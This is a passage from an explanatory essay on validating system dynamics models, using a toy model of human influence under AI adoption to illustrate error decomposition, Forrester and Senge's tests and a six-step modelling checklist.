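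For a single stock, a steady state is stable if a 1% rise in influence increases the loss by a larger percentage than it increases restoration. In the first example, which settles at 0.40, a 1% rise increases the loss by 1% and restoration by only a third of 1%, so influence falls back. A researcher might be able to judge which flow responds more strongly without knowing either equation. But the method assumes that a steady state exists, and it can't be used to calculate how long any change takes.

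### Ten years of data

Suppose that researchers could measure human influence and wanted to know whether independent rights were protecting it. The original version and the one with independent rights give these values:

| Year | Without independent rights | With independent rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.286 | 0.347 | 0.06 |
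| 100 | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.12 |

After ten years, the gap between the two versions is less than 0.01. An opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the gap would take about 27 years to grow that large. The added flow is c times the influence already lost, so it is small while people have lost little. World3's scenarios were hard to tell apart before 2000 for the same reason.

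Calibration would make this worse. If independent rights exist but a researcher leaves them out of the model, lowering *a* from 0.05 to 0.0487 brings the run within 0.003 of the true values for the whole decade, but the refitted model predicts that influence will eventually fall to about 0.03 instead of 0.27.

The make-up of the error can reveal more than its size. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, splits the average squared gap between a run and the data into three parts:

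mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2(1 − r) × product of the standard deviations

Here r is the correlation between the run and the data. Large values of the first two parts usually indicate a systematic error, while the third mostly reflects noise or short cycles.

Sterman applied this method to a model of energy and the US economy. Its figures for private investment were off by 11.7%, but nearly 90% of the squared error was in the third part, because actual investment rose and fell with a business cycle he had deliberately left out. Energy prices were off by 14%, and 58% of that squared error came from the difference in averages. The model had missed part of a long fall in prices before 1970.

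Over the first ten years, without refitting, the first two (systematic) parts make up about 95% of the squared gap between the two influence models. That would be a warning about the structure, even though the typical error is below half a percent. But seeing this takes perfect data, because random measurement errors of 0.01 would reduce the systematic share to roughly an eighth.

An ordinary significance test on ten years of realistic data would probably also lead the researcher to drop the rights flow. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, argue that modellers should instead judge a variable by how much it affects the model's behaviour. According to Sterman, they fitted artificial data with the same equation that had generated them, and moderate measurement error still made real relationships look insignificant. By their standard, the rights flow is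 clearly important, because removing it changes the eventual level from 0.27 to zero. (The researcher would still need evidence that the flow exists.)

### Forrester and Senge's tests

Forrester and Peter Senge published 17 tests for system dynamics models in 1980. Balderstone, in *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models*, counts five tests of structure, eight of behaviour and four of policy implications. Forrester and Senge wanted people other than a model's builders to help test it. They aimed to build confidence gradually, since no single test can prove a model right. Sterman turned the tests into questions, and he calls a good fit to historical data necessary but weak evidence.

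Here is how the original influence model does on some of the tests:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional consistency | Do the units match? | Yes, every term is influence per year |
| Extreme conditions | Do the equations make sense at extreme values? | Partly: x stays between 0 and 1, but people at 0 can never regain anything |
| Structure verification | Does the structure fit what people know about the system? | Doubtful: people do use one institution to correct another, but perhaps not in this proportion |
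| Parameter verification | Do the parameters fit what people know? | No, nobody has measured a or b |
| Boundary adequacy | Does the model itself generate the important causes? | No, AI's capability is not a variable |
| Behaviour reproduction | Does the model reproduce the real system's behaviour? | Unknown, because there are no data on x |
| Behaviour sensitivity | Do plausible parameter changes alter the behaviour mode? | Yes, if errors of 25% are plausible |
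| Family member | Can the model reproduce other cases of the same kind? | Untested |

With only one world to study, researchers could never run the last test on World3, but they could run it on a model of human influence because countries and organizations adopt AI at different speeds.

Few modellers are likely to run all 17 tests. In *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Zagonel and Corbet report that George Richardson, a system dynamicist at the University at Albany, told them the list was so daunting that many people might never use any of it. They reworked it into 24 questions grouped by type of modelling, so that modellers could choose the ones that suit their purpose. They also feared that ranking tests by effort and benefit would encourage people to tick as many boxes as possible with the least work.

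### A short checklist

The following six steps cover the problems that mattered most for World3 and for the small model.

1. **State the purpose.** Forrester held that a model's validity has no useful meaning apart from its purpose. The equation for x can illustrate how a missing flow changes an ending. It can't support a claim about when people will lose influence, and a modeller who wants to make such a claim needs a different model and different tests.

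2. **Define a measurable stock.** Edmonds and Gershenson contrast "a tidal wave of crime" with a 15% rise in recorded burglaries in London. Only the second refers to something definite. Writing an idea as an equation fixes how people may calculate with it, but not what it refers to. Epidemiologists use the same equation as the small model for infections that people can catch repeatedly. There, x is the share of people infected, which doctors can count. For human influence, x could be the share of an agency's AI decisions that staff can reverse within a month. That would cover only one kind of influence, but two observers could agree on its value. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger to people as a gap between AI's capability and human control, and acknowledge that neither has an agreed scale, so nobody can subtract one from the other.

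3. **List the balancing loops left out.** In *World Dynamics*, as Richardson points out in *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, Forrester left users to try out responses to shortages and pollution by changing parameters. The small model leaves out organized resistance, training programmes and customers who prefer to deal with people. Leaving something out can be a useful experiment if the modeller says so. Forrester left the suburbs out of his model of a city to see whether decay would occur without them, and it did. This showed that suburbs were not necessary for decay in the model, though they might still contribute to it in real cities.

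4. **Vary the structure before the parameters.** The five versions of the small model differ more in their endings than the 10% changes do. In a comparison that Zagonel and Corbet cite, Wakeland and Hoarfrost found that sensitivity analysis cost a lot and revealed relatively little, while checks of structure, units and boundaries were better value. They admitted that their ratings were partly subjective. Richardson advises modellers to explore several explanations for the same behaviour and to describe each change in real-world terms. "Courts hear a fifth fewer complaints" is easier for a lawyer to dispute than "c falls by 20%".

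5. **Report the share of runs in each behaviour mode.** In most of the 192,000 runs that Inman and colleagues made of the US biofuels industry, one of the industries they studied, which makes hydrocarbon fuels from cellulose, never developed. An average output would have hidden this. Suppose that a and b in the small model have best estimates of 0.03 and 0.05 and independent, normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 20%, influence eventually falls to zero in about 4% of runs. At 30%, it does so in about 13%. With independent rights added, it never does, so a single percentage for all versions would mean little. The shares are also not probabilities unless the ranges describe what is likely, and Inman and colleagues say that theirs do not. The length of the runs matters too, because a run with a = b has not come close to zero after a century.

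6. **Name in advance the observation that would separate the versions.** The two versions in the data test differ most when influence is low. At x = 0.10, influence falls by 0.0005 a year without independent rights and rises by 0.004 a year with them. Researchers therefore don't have to wait fifty years if they can find people who already have little influence. An office that automated early in an otherwise democratic country would be a poor choice, because people could restore their influence there through other institutions in both versions. A better choice would be a group with little influence anywhere. If its members regularly win and enforce claims against powerful organizations, that supports including the flow, and if they almost never do, c should be close to zero. The modeller should decide beforehand how many wins would count. Otherwise anyone can adjust c after a failed prediction,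 as with World3's resource stock.
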